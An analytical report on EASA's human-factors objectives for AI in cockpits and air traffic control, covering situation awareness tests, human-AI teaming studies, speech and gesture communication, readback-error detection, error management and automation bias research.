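Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known test of a person's situation awareness. Researchers stop a simulation at a random moment, blank the displays and ask factual questions, then check the answers against the simulator's record. In a simulation of the diversion, they might ask how much fuel is left (perception), which airports are within reach (comprehension), and where the storm will be in 45 minutes (projection).

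*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* used the technique but called it highly intrusive because it interrupts the task. Endsley had defended it in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), using results from fighter simulations. Five or six minutes after a freeze, pilots could still report what they had known, and the interruptions had no measurable effect on their performance.

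Engineers can read an AI system's stored data without stopping anything, but the system may not use those data in its decisions. If it contains a language model, they can ask it the same questions as the pilot, but it may generate a plausible answer that has little to do with how it reached its recommendation. Changing an input is a better test. If engineers double the fuel consumption and the system's latest departure time stays the same, the system isn't using the fuel figure to calculate that time.

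Combining the scores is also difficult because an average does not show whether the pilot and the system made the same errors. If each answers eight out of ten questions correctly, the average is 80% whether they miss the same two questions or different ones. Both are right on eight questions in the first case, but on only six in the second. The less their errors overlap, the more they can correct each other, so a lower match can be the better outcome if they communicate well.

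Such questions also don't show what each member knows about the other. EASA expects this mutual knowledge under HF-09, the objective on reassigning tasks. A pilot could answer every question about fuel and weather correctly without realising that the system still listed North as open. To test for mutual knowledge, researchers would have to ask the pilot what the system's picture of the situation contained, and check what the system had recorded about the pilot's.

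*Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023), which proposes a framework for human-AI teams, argues that a team's awareness belongs to the whole team and cannot be divided into individual scores. On this view, team versions of SAGAT capture only a small part of that awareness, and a test after the task is unreliable because awareness keeps changing.

The framework favours a method close to CAST, the Co-ordinated Assessment of Situation Awareness of Teams, which Jamie Gorman and colleagues published in 2006. Researchers present the team with an unexpected obstacle and record how the members notice it, tell each other and respond. An applicant could test the diversion system this way by cutting off its airport data and watching whether the pair discovered the fault before running out of options.

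CAST tests the exchange that EASA cares about, but each obstacle covers only one situation, and a capable pilot may overcome it without the system's help. An applicant who used both methods could show that the pilot's and the system's pictures of the situation agreed on named items, and that the two recovered from particular surprises. That would be useful evidence for HF-27, but it could not show that the pictures would match throughout an ordinary flight.

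### Experiments with machine teammates

The most relevant experiments used simulated drone crews. For *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir, Nancy Cooke and Christopher Myers studied three-member teams that used a drone to photograph targets. A navigator supplied the route, a pilot flew the drone, and a photographer took the pictures. They communicated by text and had to agree on a height and speed that suited each photograph.

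The researchers compared three groups of ten teams. The pilot was a computer model of human thinking in the first group, an inexperienced person in the second, and an experienced member of the research team in the third. Teams with the computer pilot did as well on the overall mission as those with the inexperienced person, but handled individual targets less efficiently. Teams with the experienced pilot did best.

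In *Team Situation Awareness Within the Context of Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2017), Demir, McNeese and Cooke found that teams with the synthetic pilot volunteered less information than all-human teams, and that volunteering information was associated with better team awareness. This is directly relevant to HF-02, because a system that answers every question correctly may still be a poor partner if it waits for someone to ask.

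With only ten teams per condition, the study could have missed moderate differences. The synthetic pilot also had a very limited command of language and needed clearly worded messages. Current language models have largely removed that obstacle, so the older results are better evidence for the value of anticipating a teammate's needs than for what machines can now do.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested language models in a scenario very close to HF-05. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 played a flight engineer whose captain wanted to delay landing while the cabin crew prepared the passengers. The model told him that the aircraft had 5,000 pounds of usable fuel and was burning 220 a minute. It recommended starting the approach immediately and giving the cabin crew ten minutes.

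At that rate, the fuel would last about 23 minutes. The captain wanted another 15 minutes, which would use 3,300 pounds and leave less than eight minutes of flight. When he persisted, the model refused to give him the more comfortable landing figure he expected and warned that they would not reach the runway unless they began descending within a couple of minutes.

The scenario resembles United Airlines flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978 while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. Ten people died. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change the captain's mind. The model was more direct, although it may have learned about this well-known accident in training.

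The captain was also following a script. He held out for his first three lines whatever the engineer said, then gave way to an argument that set a deadline for the approach and addressed his worry about the cabin. The test therefore shows that a model can produce the kind of argument HF-05 describes. It does not show whether a real captain would listen, or whether the model would stay quiet when the captain was right.

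Other work with language models concerns slower tasks. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. People who worked alone with AI on product ideas did about as well as pairs without it, but the participants didn't have to keep track of a changing situation together.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Few of the systems could discuss a disagreement, so the finding doesn't rule out a benefit from the exchanges that EASA describes, but it does mean that an applicant should have to demonstrate that benefit.

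### Teammate or tool

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004), sets out what a machine would need to be a teammate. It starts from joint activity, in which people coordinate because each depends on what the others do. Participants have to be able to predict and direct one another, and to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. They also enter a "basic compact", a usually unspoken commitment to keep coordinating and to warn the others if they can no longer do their part.

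EASA's objectives cover much of this list. HF-03 concerns common ground, the corollaries to HF-05 and HF-06 let the pilot direct the system, and HF-06 has the system report its own failures. The commitment is the hardest part to reproduce. A first officer who sees the captain struggling will abandon other work to help because they accept responsibility for the flight. Designers can program a system to offer help in situations they foresee, but the system has not accepted that responsibility.

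The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks that the teammate idea misleads designers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argued that a high level of automation is compatible with a high level of human control. As Papenfuß and colleagues describe his position, AI should be a "super-tool" that enhances human performance. Designers who model a machine on a human colleague may neglect what computers do better than people, such as displaying large amounts of data at once. People may also assume that such a machine has judgement and responsibility that it lacks. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had similarly argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack qualities people rely on in teammates, and that designers should use robots to complement people instead.

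The diversion partly supports Shneiderman's argument. A map could have shown the storm's predicted path, the aircraft's arrival time at each airport and the latest moment to leave. The pilot would have seen the problem with North immediately, without having to consider or reject a proposal. But the map would not have reflected the controller's message, and it could not have helped a pilot who was busy with the cabin crew and not looking at it. An alarm and a way to enter corrections would solve both problems, but a tool with those features would do most of what EASA asks of a collaborator.

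Defenders of the term "teaming" reply that it describes how the work fits together and does not imply equality. The US National Academies made this argument in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which kept the idea of a team but held that people should be in charge of it. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) treats the person and the machine as two cognitive agents that monitor and adapt to each other's state, but it also reserves leadership for the person.

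The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA say that an AI system should only present options, never a fixed outcome, and should show how it selected them and how confident it is. They say the pilot should choose and initiate any action. This would exclude the automatic decisions that define Level 2, including those of a silent 2A system. It would allow the diversion assistant, as long as it showed its confidence and offered South as one option among several.

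## Speech and other ways of communicating

A pilot who rejects a diversion needs a way to tell the system why, and the system needs a way to answer. EASA calls communication "paramount" for collaboration because the pilot and the system use it to share the information their goal depends on. At Level 2A, the crew learns the fixed division of tasks in training, so the system mostly has to report what it is deciding and doing. At Level 2B, the plan and the division of tasks can change in flight, so both the crew and the system have to learn of each change as it happens.

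### Objectives that depend on the channel

Sixteen of EASA's human-factors objectives, HF-10 to HF-25, concern how the end user and the system communicate. They come in a separate section from the teaming objectives, and nothing in their wording limits them to Level 2B. Most of them depend on the channel that the designers choose:

| Objectives | Condition in the wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
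| HF-10 to HF-15 | Spoken natural language | Acknowledging, detecting and repairing errors, taking turns, stating limits |
| HF-16 | Spoken procedural language | Syntax that is easy to learn |
| HF-17 to HF-20 | Gesture | Intuitive signs, accidental movements, feedback |
| HF-21 | Spoken natural language | Switching speech off in favour of another channel |
| HF-22 and HF-23 | Spoken language of either kind | Judging the dialogue and changing the style of speech |
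| HF-24 and HF-25 | None | Combining and adapting channels |

As worded, objectives HF-10 to HF-15 would apply to a Level 1B assistant that suggests radio frequencies aloud, but not to a virtual co-pilot with only a screen and buttons. EASA also scales its objectives by AI level and criticality, so the wording alone doesn't determine everything an applicant has to do. Starting from the communication channel still makes sense, because a pilot can mishear a frequency announced by a system of any level.

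The word "spoken" leaves a gap, because HF-10 to HF-15 would not apply if a pilot typed a question to an assistant and got an answer to a different question. HF-24 has no condition and is too broad. Its anticipated means of compliance calls for several modes of interaction, so read literally, it would require a second channel even for a tool that only draws a predicted climb rate on a controller's screen.

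### Natural speech

EASA distinguishes spoken natural language, which is ordinary conversation, from spoken procedural language, which has a restricted vocabulary and a strict syntax. Natural language lets either side ask for clarification, but it also leaves more room for error. EASA warns that misinterpretation can add to workload and frustrate users, especially if the system has no other interface.

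Under HF-10, the system should process the end user's requests, responses and reactions, and acknowledge the user's intentions. It has to detect speech, recognise that it calls for a response, extract the intent and act on it. Recognising which speech is meant for the system is hard in a cockpit, where pilots also talk to each other, the cabin crew and controllers.

EASA adds that the interface should be transparent enough for the user to notice a wrong interpretation, so an acknowledgement needs to state what the system understood. If a pilot asks for heading 330 and the system sets 030, the pilot can hear the mistake in the reply "heading zero three zero" but not in "done". Pilots already do this when they read back a controller's instructions.

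HF-11 and HF-12 cover cases where the end user gets the system's message wrong. EASA distinguishes misunderstanding, where the listener fails to grasp the full literal meaning, from misinterpretation, where the listener fills in something the speaker left unsaid, but not as the speaker intended.

A system might announce "three three zero", meaning a heading. A pilot who hears only "three zero", because a radio call covered the first digit, has misunderstood. A pilot who hears every digit but selects flight level 330, or about 33,000 feet, has misinterpreted. Repeating the number more loudly would help the first pilot but not the second, who needs to hear the word "heading".

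The system should monitor both the user's replies and their use of the controls to detect misunderstandings. EASA's signs of misinterpretation include an unexpected result, several similar requests in a short time, and later corrections. Some of these could equally mean that the system has misheard the user. For example, a pilot who asks for the same chart three times has probably understood the system. HF-12 mentions only the end user's errors, so an applicant who followed it too literally could build a system that repeats its explanation when it has misheard the pilot.

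HF-13 is about repairing communication that has gone wrong. The system can repeat the message with emphasis on the part that went wrong, ask a question, add context, or use a display or vibration as well as speech. EASA does not rank these options and allows the system to combine them.

Under HF-14, the system should not interfere with the user's other conversations or activities. EASA expects it to take turns, stay silent while someone else is speaking, and recognise phrases that close an exchange. The system may interrupt with an urgent message if the crew is not dealing with the problem. This is hard to judge because silent pilots may be thinking about the problem or may not have noticed it. EASA acknowledges that the system may lack the non-verbal cues that people use to tell the difference.

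Under HF-15, the system should be able to give information about its own capabilities and limitations. The concern is that human-like speech encourages "erroneous optimistic confidence", but the means of compliance describes this problem without giving a method for meeting the objective. An applicant could list the limitations in the manual, but a pilot would find a warning at the relevant moment more useful, such as a notice that the system cannot hear the cabin intercom.

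### One misheard heading

An exchange in *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on software that monitors readbacks, contains a realistic error. A controller told an Air China flight to turn right to heading 330, and the pilot read back "turn right 30". The same slip could happen inside a cockpit where a virtual co-pilot handles the radio and passes instructions to the pilot by voice. If the aircraft was flying west, on heading 270, the repair might go like this:

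1. The system announces "turn right, heading three three zero". A radio call covers the first digit of the heading.
2. The pilot answers "right, zero three zero" and turns the heading selector to 030.
3. The system compares the reply and the selector with the instruction, and finds that both are wrong in the same way (HF-11).
4. The radio is still busy, so the system would normally wait. Because the aircraft is about to turn to the wrong heading, it interrupts (HF-14). It announces "check heading, three three zero", stressing the first digit, and flashes 330 beside the selector (HF-13).
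5. The pilot repeats "three three zero" and resets the selector. The system checks the selector as well as the words before it treats the error as resolved.

A system that tracked only the flight path could not have raised an alarm about the error until the aircraft had turned too far. Both headings require a right turn, of 60 degrees to reach 330 and 120 degrees to reach 030. At 2 degrees a second, a typical rate for an airliner at 250 knots, the two turns are identical for the first 30 seconds.

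This repair works only if the system recognized the controller's words correctly. If the controller had said 030, the system would have led the pilot to abandon the correct heading. A pilot who was also listening to the radio might notice the error, or could ask the controller to repeat the instruction. Handing the radio to a virtual co-pilot frees the pilot from listening but removes that check.

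### Procedural language and gesture

A procedural message names a parameter, gives its value, adds a qualifier if necessary, and has a set form of acknowledgement. EASA expects this structure to reduce errors and make the remaining ones easier to spot. For example, if the word "heading" drops out, the listener can tell that something is missing. But users have to remember the syntax and vocabulary, and they can rely less on context. A request like "Keep us clear of that cloud", which is easy to say to a colleague, doesn't fit the format because it contains neither a parameter nor a value.

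Under HF-16, users should be able to learn and apply the syntax easily. EASA provides no means of compliance for this objective. Pilots and controllers start with an advantage because they already use a procedural language on the radio.

EASA treats gesture as one-way communication, in which sensors track the user's body or eyes and the system interprets the movements as commands. Under HF-17, gestures should match their commands intuitively, such as pointing a finger up for a climb and down for a descent. Users should be able to cancel a gesture and should not have to make one when their hands are busy. The system should also recognise gestures from either hand. This matters on an Airbus with sidesticks, where the captain normally steers with the left hand and the first officer with the right.

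The system should ignore unintentional gestures (HF-18) but recognise what the user intends (HF-19), and these aims conflict. Pilots point at things while they talk, and turbulence moves their arms. A filter strict enough to ignore these movements would also miss some real commands. Eye movements are probably the worst case because pilots constantly scan their instruments.

Under HF-20, the system should acknowledge a gesture with suitable feedback, such as a pulsing green light when the radio is busy. EASA advises against red, which certification rules associate with warnings. A 2B system could not rely on gesture alone because it needs another channel for its replies.

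### When speech stops working

Under HF-21, the user should be able to switch off natural speech and use another channel. EASA says a mute function is not enough, because the system still has to get its information to the user. The system should confirm that the replacement channel works, draw attention to new information there, and provide a way back to speech. If its own accuracy falls too low, the system should also announce that it intends to stop using speech.

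Under HF-22, the system should assess how well the dialogue is going. EASA sets no measure or threshold, but says that users will mostly notice a decline when the system is no longer "right first time". An applicant could therefore count how many requests succeed at the first attempt. The system would have to infer this from repeated requests and corrections, since it may assign full confidence to a word it has misheard.

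EASA contradicts itself on whether procedural language can replace natural speech. In the text accompanying HF-21, it says that noise and stressed voices can degrade natural speech, and that procedural language is "not an alternative" in those conditions. Yet its means of compliance for HF-23 has the system switch from natural to procedural language when performance degrades.

The two passages are compatible if the right response depends on what has gone wrong. If noise is the problem, the system should switch to a display, because noise masks procedural words as well as ordinary ones. If the sound is clear but the pilot's wording is ambiguous, fixed phrases should help. Fixed phrases can sometimes help with noise too, because a system choosing among a few phrases can identify a partly masked word that it would miss in free conversation. An applicant would have to test both fixed phrases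 and free conversation at several noise levels. The system would also have to determine why a dialogue was failing, which HF-22 does not explicitly require.

HF-24 and HF-25 are about matching the communication channel to the situation. EASA suggests voice when the user's hands are occupied, and a display or vibration when the user is busy listening. During a difficult landing, a pilot has both hands on the controls, is watching the runway and may be listening to the tower. EASA's advice can then conflict, because having both hands occupied favours voice but listening to the tower rules it out.

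Under HF-25, the system should automatically adapt its communication channel to the user's workload, fatigue or preferences. EASA's guidance softens this by having the system propose the change first and letting the user override it. This gives an overloaded pilot one more proposal to deal with. EASA also allows applicants to tie the channel to a flight event in advance, which avoids the extra proposal and is easier to learn.

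### How well software follows aviation speech

In *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs*, Chung (2026) trained an audio-input language model to transcribe air traffic radio. Its word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken) was 16.7% on real recordings of Czech-accented English. The rate was 1.18% in another test, which seems to have used simulated controller speech.

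One instruction in the real recordings was "csa six bravo charlie contact ruzyne ground one two one decimal nine". It has twelve words. If errors struck each word independently, the chance of transcribing the whole instruction correctly would be:

Real radio: (1 − 0.167)¹² ≈ 11%

Simulated speech: (1 − 0.0118)¹² ≈ 87%

The figure for real radio is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in the worst recordings. Even so, a virtual co-pilot with this error rate would need to check many of its instructions with someone.

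Chung excluded utterances of fewer than four words from the test because they can distort the error rate. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it leaves out phrases such as "affirm", "negative" and "say again", which spoken repair under HF-13 depends on. Accents also affect the error rate. Chung cites Wee and colleagues, who trained speech recognisers on Southeast Asian accents and reached an error rate of 9.82% on that speech, lower than that of models trained on Western accents. An applicant would need recordings from every region where the system was to operate.

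A word error rate also gives "ehm" the same weight as a digit in a heading. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) instead classifies readbacks by type of error and level of risk, which is closer to what a safety assessment needs. In its examples, an "ehm" before a correct readback is harmless, while leaving out the assigned heading prevents the controller from verifying the aircraft's track.

To check a readback, software also has to pick out the callsign, the command and the value. Chung scored this with F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the true labels it found. The model scored 0.955 for callsigns but only 0.667 for commands and 0.674 for values. It got everything right in 21 of 56 samples.

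Chung mainly blames inconsistent reference labels. One reference, for example, included the word "at" in "at one four knots", and the model lost marks for leaving it out. That explains some of the errors. But the model had scored above 0.97 in all three categories on its training data, and a drop of this size also occurs when a model has partly memorised that data.

The test seems to have used written transcripts, so speech recognition would add further errors. Chung cites an earlier system, by Khalil and colleagues, that distinguished pilots from controllers. Its F1 score was 0.87 with human transcripts and 0.53 with automatic ones.

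Results for catching readback errors vary widely. In a comparison by Pilmannová, people were 95.6% accurate and an automated system was 59.9% accurate. Helmke reported a detection rate above 80% on a private dataset. In the Air China exchange from *SCOPE*, a language model correctly rejected the readback after a simpler component had accepted it. The pilot had also given the flight number as 1118 instead of 118, so it is unclear from the rejection alone which error the model caught. In a second example, the language model accepted a correct readback that the simpler component had rejected over a difference in wording.

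False alarms like that one could make a monitor useless. If one readback in 100 contained an error, and software caught 80% of the errors but also flagged 5% of correct readbacks, then 1,000 readbacks would produce 8 useful alerts and about 50 false ones. A controller would soon stop paying attention to the alerts.

### Language models and the missing breakthroughs

In Issue 02, EASA wrote that existing technology might be sufficient for Levels 1 and 2A, but that Level 2B would probably need "further breakthroughs in the capability of communication and reasoning". That view of what models can do is now largely out of date. Current language models can hold a free conversation, ask for clarification and defend a plan. The model that played a flight engineer in the fuel scenario did the arithmetic and kept to its position when the captain disagreed. Models still have trouble hearing every word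 on a noisy radio, but that problem is much narrower than the one EASA described.

The European Cockpit Association is more cautious. Halldale quotes it as warning against rules that could be read as granting AI operational authority at "the current level of technological maturity". This objection applies more to 2B's partial authority than to its dialogue, since a system can hold a conversation without any power to decide.

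The radio studies tested transcription and readback checks, and the fuel scenario used a scripted captain. None of them measured how well a pilot and an assistant repair misunderstandings in a noisy cockpit, which is what HF-10 to HF-13 call for. An applicant would have to measure that and also show that serious errors are rare.

Small tests can't show that a system's error rate is very low. Even if Chung's model had been right on all 56 samples, its true error rate could have been about 5%. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a system misreads fewer than one command in 10,000, an applicant would need to test it on about 30,000 representative commands without an error.

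Procedural language makes such a test feasible. A command to turn left or right to any of 360 headings has only 720 versions, and 50 speakers could record them all in 36,000 utterances. Nobody can list every way of asking for a turn in natural speech, so a test can only sample them.

Training data are another obstacle. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says that a machine-learning system's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. A manufacturer that buys a language model usually cannot inspect either. *Building Trust in the Skies* (2026), a paper on aviation safety analysis, points out that language models do not reliably identify the source of a recommendation, so engineers cannot validate it. It adds that the models' knowledge stops at a cutoff date, so they can miss recent airworthiness directives. A designer could supply current documents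 and display the passage behind each answer, but the model could still misread it.

EASA's position on language models has changed since 2024. In Issue 02, EASA cited a language model as an example of a natural-language interface, but it left generative language models, which it grouped with hybrid AI, for later issues. It therefore wrote objectives for conversation before its guidance covered the technology most likely to meet them.

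mefby reports that proposed Issue 03 brings large language models into scope and allows off-the-shelf models, subject to strict limits on criticality and careful evaluation of their performance. The essay covers only the draft's opening chapters, so it does not show whether EASA has changed HF-10 through HF-25. EASA's announcement of the draft does not mention language models, but the agency's September paper lists them among the "emerging technologies" for discussion at its AI conference.

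A manufacturer could work within strict limits by using the language model only to turn the pilot's sentence into a structured command. Conventional software would check that the aircraft could safely carry out the command, and the system would read it back before acting. EASA applies similar reasoning to the AI tools that aviation organisations use, which may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. But if the model produced a heading of 030 instead of 330, conventional software could not catch the error, because both are valid headings. Only the pilot knows which one they asked for, so this design still depends on the pilot listening to the readback.

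## Human error and system failure

A readback protects a flight only if the pilot listens to it, and tired or busy pilots sometimes don't. European rules already account for such mistakes. CS 25.1302, a certification specification for large aeroplanes, requires installed equipment to let the flight crew manage errors in using it, "to the extent practicable". The rule covers errors that a manufacturer can reasonably expect in service from a crew acting in good faith, but not errors of skill in manual flying.

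EASA expects AI to introduce new kinds of error. As systems become more reliable, users may depend on them without understanding where they fail. A system may also use far more data than a person can follow, which makes its output hard to judge. A system that can handle many tasks can also fail in ways that nobody trained the user to recognise. EASA therefore adds nine objectives on errors and failures, HF-26 to HF-34. They apply to end users in general, including air traffic controllers, whereas CS 25.1302 covers flight crews.

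### Five kinds of error

| Error | Example | What EASA expects AI to change |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: acting on a wrong output without checking it | The system blames the left engine, and the pilot shuts it down although the gauges show that the right one is failing | More likely from Level 1B to 2A, and again from 2A to 2B |
| Omission: leaving a task undone | The pilot doesn't extend the flaps, believing that the system will | Users may misremember who holds a task |
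| Slip: doing something other than what one intended | The pilot means to reject a new speed but presses "accept" | More significant, because users have more outputs to acknowledge and approve |
| Lapse: forgetting | The pilot plans to check the weather after a radio call and never does | No improvement, and users may stop looking things up because the AI "has it covered" |
| Mistake: carrying out a bad plan as intended | The pilot uses a dry-runway stopping distance on a wet runway | More likely if users misread or misapply the system's solutions |

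The list mixes two classifications. Commission and omission describe whether the person acted, while slips, lapses and mistakes describe how the person went wrong. A pilot who accidentally accepts a wrong speed has made both a slip and an error of commission, so an applicant who counts errors by type could count it twice.

EASA says that CS 25.1302 excludes slips, on the assumption that pilots have the skill to operate the aircraft. But the passage EASA quotes excludes only errors in manual control. Pressing the wrong button on an AI assistant isn't manual control, so the rule arguably already covers it.

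Slips are expected to rise mostly because each approval request gives the pilot another chance to press the wrong button. If an assistant asked for approval 40 times a flight and the pilot pressed the wrong button once in every 1,000 requests, a wrong press would occur about once every 25 flights. With only four requests a flight, it would occur about once every 250 flights.

### Human-AI resource management

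Airlines train pilots in crew resource management, the use of all available equipment, procedures and people to fly safely. The training covers communication, decision-making and teamwork, and teaches junior pilots to speak up when a captain is wrong. EASA proposes a counterpart for people and machines called human-AI resource management. It says the concept needs defining but does not define it. Under HF-27, the applicant should design the system to minimise errors in human-AI resource management.

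Crew resource management works mainly by training both members of a crew, whereas HF-27 is addressed to the designer, who has to build the machine's part in the teamwork in advance.

EASA lists six ways in which human-AI teamwork can fail. It names the AI level for only two of them, mismatched pictures of the situation and disputes over authority. The levels in the last column for the other four follow from EASA's definitions.

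| Failure | Example | Where it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Broken task allocation | The pilot moves the flaps while the system is controlling them | Both. EASA writes of a "predefined" pattern, which fits 2A, but users can also lose track of a changing one |
| Teamwork breakdown | The pilot distrusts the system and repeats all its work | Both |
| Weak cross-checking | An airline replaces one pilot with a system but keeps a procedure written for two people | Both |
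| Miscommunication | The pilot takes a heading for a flight level | Both |
| Mismatched pictures | The pilot has begun a go-around, but the system is still configuring the aircraft to land | Both |
| Dispute over authority | The pilot and the system keep proposing different airports | 2B only |

None of the listed failures is unique to Level 2A. Disputes are specific to Level 2B because a 2B system can argue for its preferred outcome, while a 2A pilot can end a dispute with a veto. A 2B system could help end disputes by dropping a rejected proposal until it receives new information.

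The most useful guidance is on cross-checking. If a system replaces a person, the revised procedures should be at least as effective as those for two people. This gives applicants a benchmark, but a weaker one than it seems. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews in a simulated flight task were no better than individuals at avoiding errors caused by an automated aid.

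### Preventing errors and handling failures

HF-26 is about errors that a poor design leads users to make, for example by requiring them to read a number on one screen, remember it and type it into another. (EASA deals with the model's own errors separately, in its guidance on training and testing models.) The applicant should bring together data scientists, aviation experts, ethicists and interface designers, use familiar layouts and consistent terms, and test the system on a wide range of users.

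Under HF-28, the system should tolerate user errors, which means it keeps working as intended when a user makes one. It should check the format of each entry, explain what was wrong, ask for the entry again and log the error for later analysis. A format check would catch letters typed into an altitude field but not a wrong altitude.

Under HF-29, there should be opportunities to detect an error. The system can display or read back an entry before acting on it. It can also detect that something expected hasn't happened, such as a change of radio frequency when an aircraft enters the busy airspace around an airport. The user should then be able to correct the entry by the same or another method and get confirmation of the new value.

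The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI when doing so took extra effort. A pilot who has to open three menus to reject a flap setting may likewise be less likely to correct a wrong one.

Under HF-30, the system should have efficient means to tell the user about a detected error. EASA provides no means of compliance for it.

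The remaining four objectives cover failures of the system:

- **HF-31:** diagnose the failure, and tell the user what went wrong, why, and how it affects the output.
- **HF-32:** propose a solution, such as a backup system or a manual procedure.
- **HF-33:** help to carry out the solution once the user has confirmed it.
- **HF-34:** tell the user that the system keeps logs of its failures.

Some of this guidance would suit office software better than a cockpit. For HF-32, EASA wants users to know when normal service will resume and where to seek support, but a pilot on approach more urgently needs to know which functions still work.

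HF-31 also assumes that the system can detect its own failures. If a vision model mistakes a taxiway for a runway with high confidence, nothing has broken and there may be no fault to diagnose. EASA's guidance on safety risk mitigation partly addresses this with a separate monitor that checks the model's output and a conventional backup that takes over when necessary. EASA considers higher AI levels more likely to need this protection. However, the backup may not perform all the same tasks, so switching to it can leave the user with unexpected work.

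EASA mentions no change to these objectives in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03, but it says the draft explores Level 3 operations where the end user is remote or absent. An absent user can't receive an error message or confirm a repair, so HF-30 to HF-33 would need rewriting for those operations.

### A task that nobody holds

Suppose a virtual co-pilot handles the radio during cruise in a single-pilot aircraft. As the workload falls, the system hands the radio back to the pilot and changes a label on the display from "radio: system" to "radio: pilot". The pilot is talking to the cabin crew, misses the change, and still believes the system has the radio. A controller then tells the aircraft to change frequency, and nobody answers.

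EASA's safeguards would work on this case as follows:

1. **Prevention (HF-26).** User trials might reveal that pilots overlook the label. The designers could then add a sound or require a spoken acknowledgement.
2. **Clear allocation (HF-27).** EASA expects the user to have an exhaustive account of who holds which task. The label provides it, but only to a pilot who looks.
3. **Tolerance (HF-28).** The pilot has entered nothing, so the system has no entry to check. It could answer the controller itself, but EASA allows each task only one holder, so it would first have to take the radio back.
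4. **Detection (HF-29).** The aircraft enters the airspace around the airport without changing frequency, and the system flags the missing action. This is the first safeguard to catch the error. It works only if the system keeps monitoring tasks that it has given away.
5. **Notification (HF-30).** "Frequency change overdue" could make things worse, because the pilot might take it as a report that the system is dealing with the problem. "You have the radio, change frequency" names the holder.
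6. **Failure management (HF-31 to HF-33).** These objectives contribute little, since every component has worked as designed.
7. **Logs (HF-28 and HF-34).** The log could show a completed handover followed by a pilot who ignored a call. To find the real cause, investigators would also need to know that the pilot never acknowledged the new label.

A missed call may be detected late. If the warning comes two minutes afterwards, an aircraft flying at 250 knots will have travelled more than 8 nautical miles.

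A better design would leave the radio with the system until the pilot said "my radio". If the pilot didn't reply, the system would keep answering calls and repeat the request. If the system was handing over the radio because it could no longer pick up the controller's calls, waiting wouldn't help, and it would need an alarm that the pilot couldn't easily miss.

At 2A, the handback would come at a fixed point, such as the start of the descent, so a pilot who forgot about it could still see that the descent had begun. The HF-09 guidance on keeping both members aware of task changes therefore matters most at 2B.

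*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié and Kebir, 2026) describes an interface that shows who owns each task and what the automation proposes to do next. Veyrié and Kebir also held workshops with expert controllers on how far to delegate and when to make transitions. Workshops can show what controllers would accept, but they can't measure how many would notice a lost task on a busy shift.

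A misunderstanding about what conventional automation was controlling has already contributed to an accident. On approach to San Francisco in 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 expected the autothrottle to maintain their speed. Earlier inputs had left it in a mode that did not control speed, and the crew were not controlling it either. The aircraft slowed to about 103 knots, 34 knots below its target, and struck a seawall short of the runway, killing three people.

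### Automation bias and complacency

Two habits, complacency and automation bias, could produce the errors that concern EASA. Complacency is checking automation too little because it usually works. Automation bias is relying on the automation's output while discounting information that contradicts it. Researchers who study automation bias use "omission" differently from EASA, to mean missing a problem because the automation did not flag it.

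In a classic simulator study, *Electronic Checklists* (1992), Kathleen Mosier, Everett Palmer and Asaf Degani gave pilots an engine-fire scenario in which an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine. Three-quarters of the pilots using the automated checklist shut that engine down, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist.

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to report. All the pilots who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine. Afterwards, about two-thirds remembered at least one sign confirming the fire that the simulator had never shown.

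*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, added a comparison with people who had no aid. Students using a computer aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3%. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports an error rate of about 65% when the aid gave false prompts, even though the flight instruments contradicted them.

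The aids in these studies were simple by current standards, and their mistakes were often visible on the instruments. A learned model's errors may be harder to see. Current systems are also more accurate, which could make people check less. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993) that people detected about 33% of failures when an automated monitor's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it varied.

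In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025), Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues had 204 students control simulated air traffic. For half of the students, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts by itself. This roughly matches EASA's distinction between support (Level 1) and automatic action (Level 2), although the software had no AI level because it was not described as machine learning.

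Both versions handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts. An aircraft at 510 knots covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the 5-mile minimum separation. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved (p = 0.14), and students who had only the highlighting raised more false alarms.

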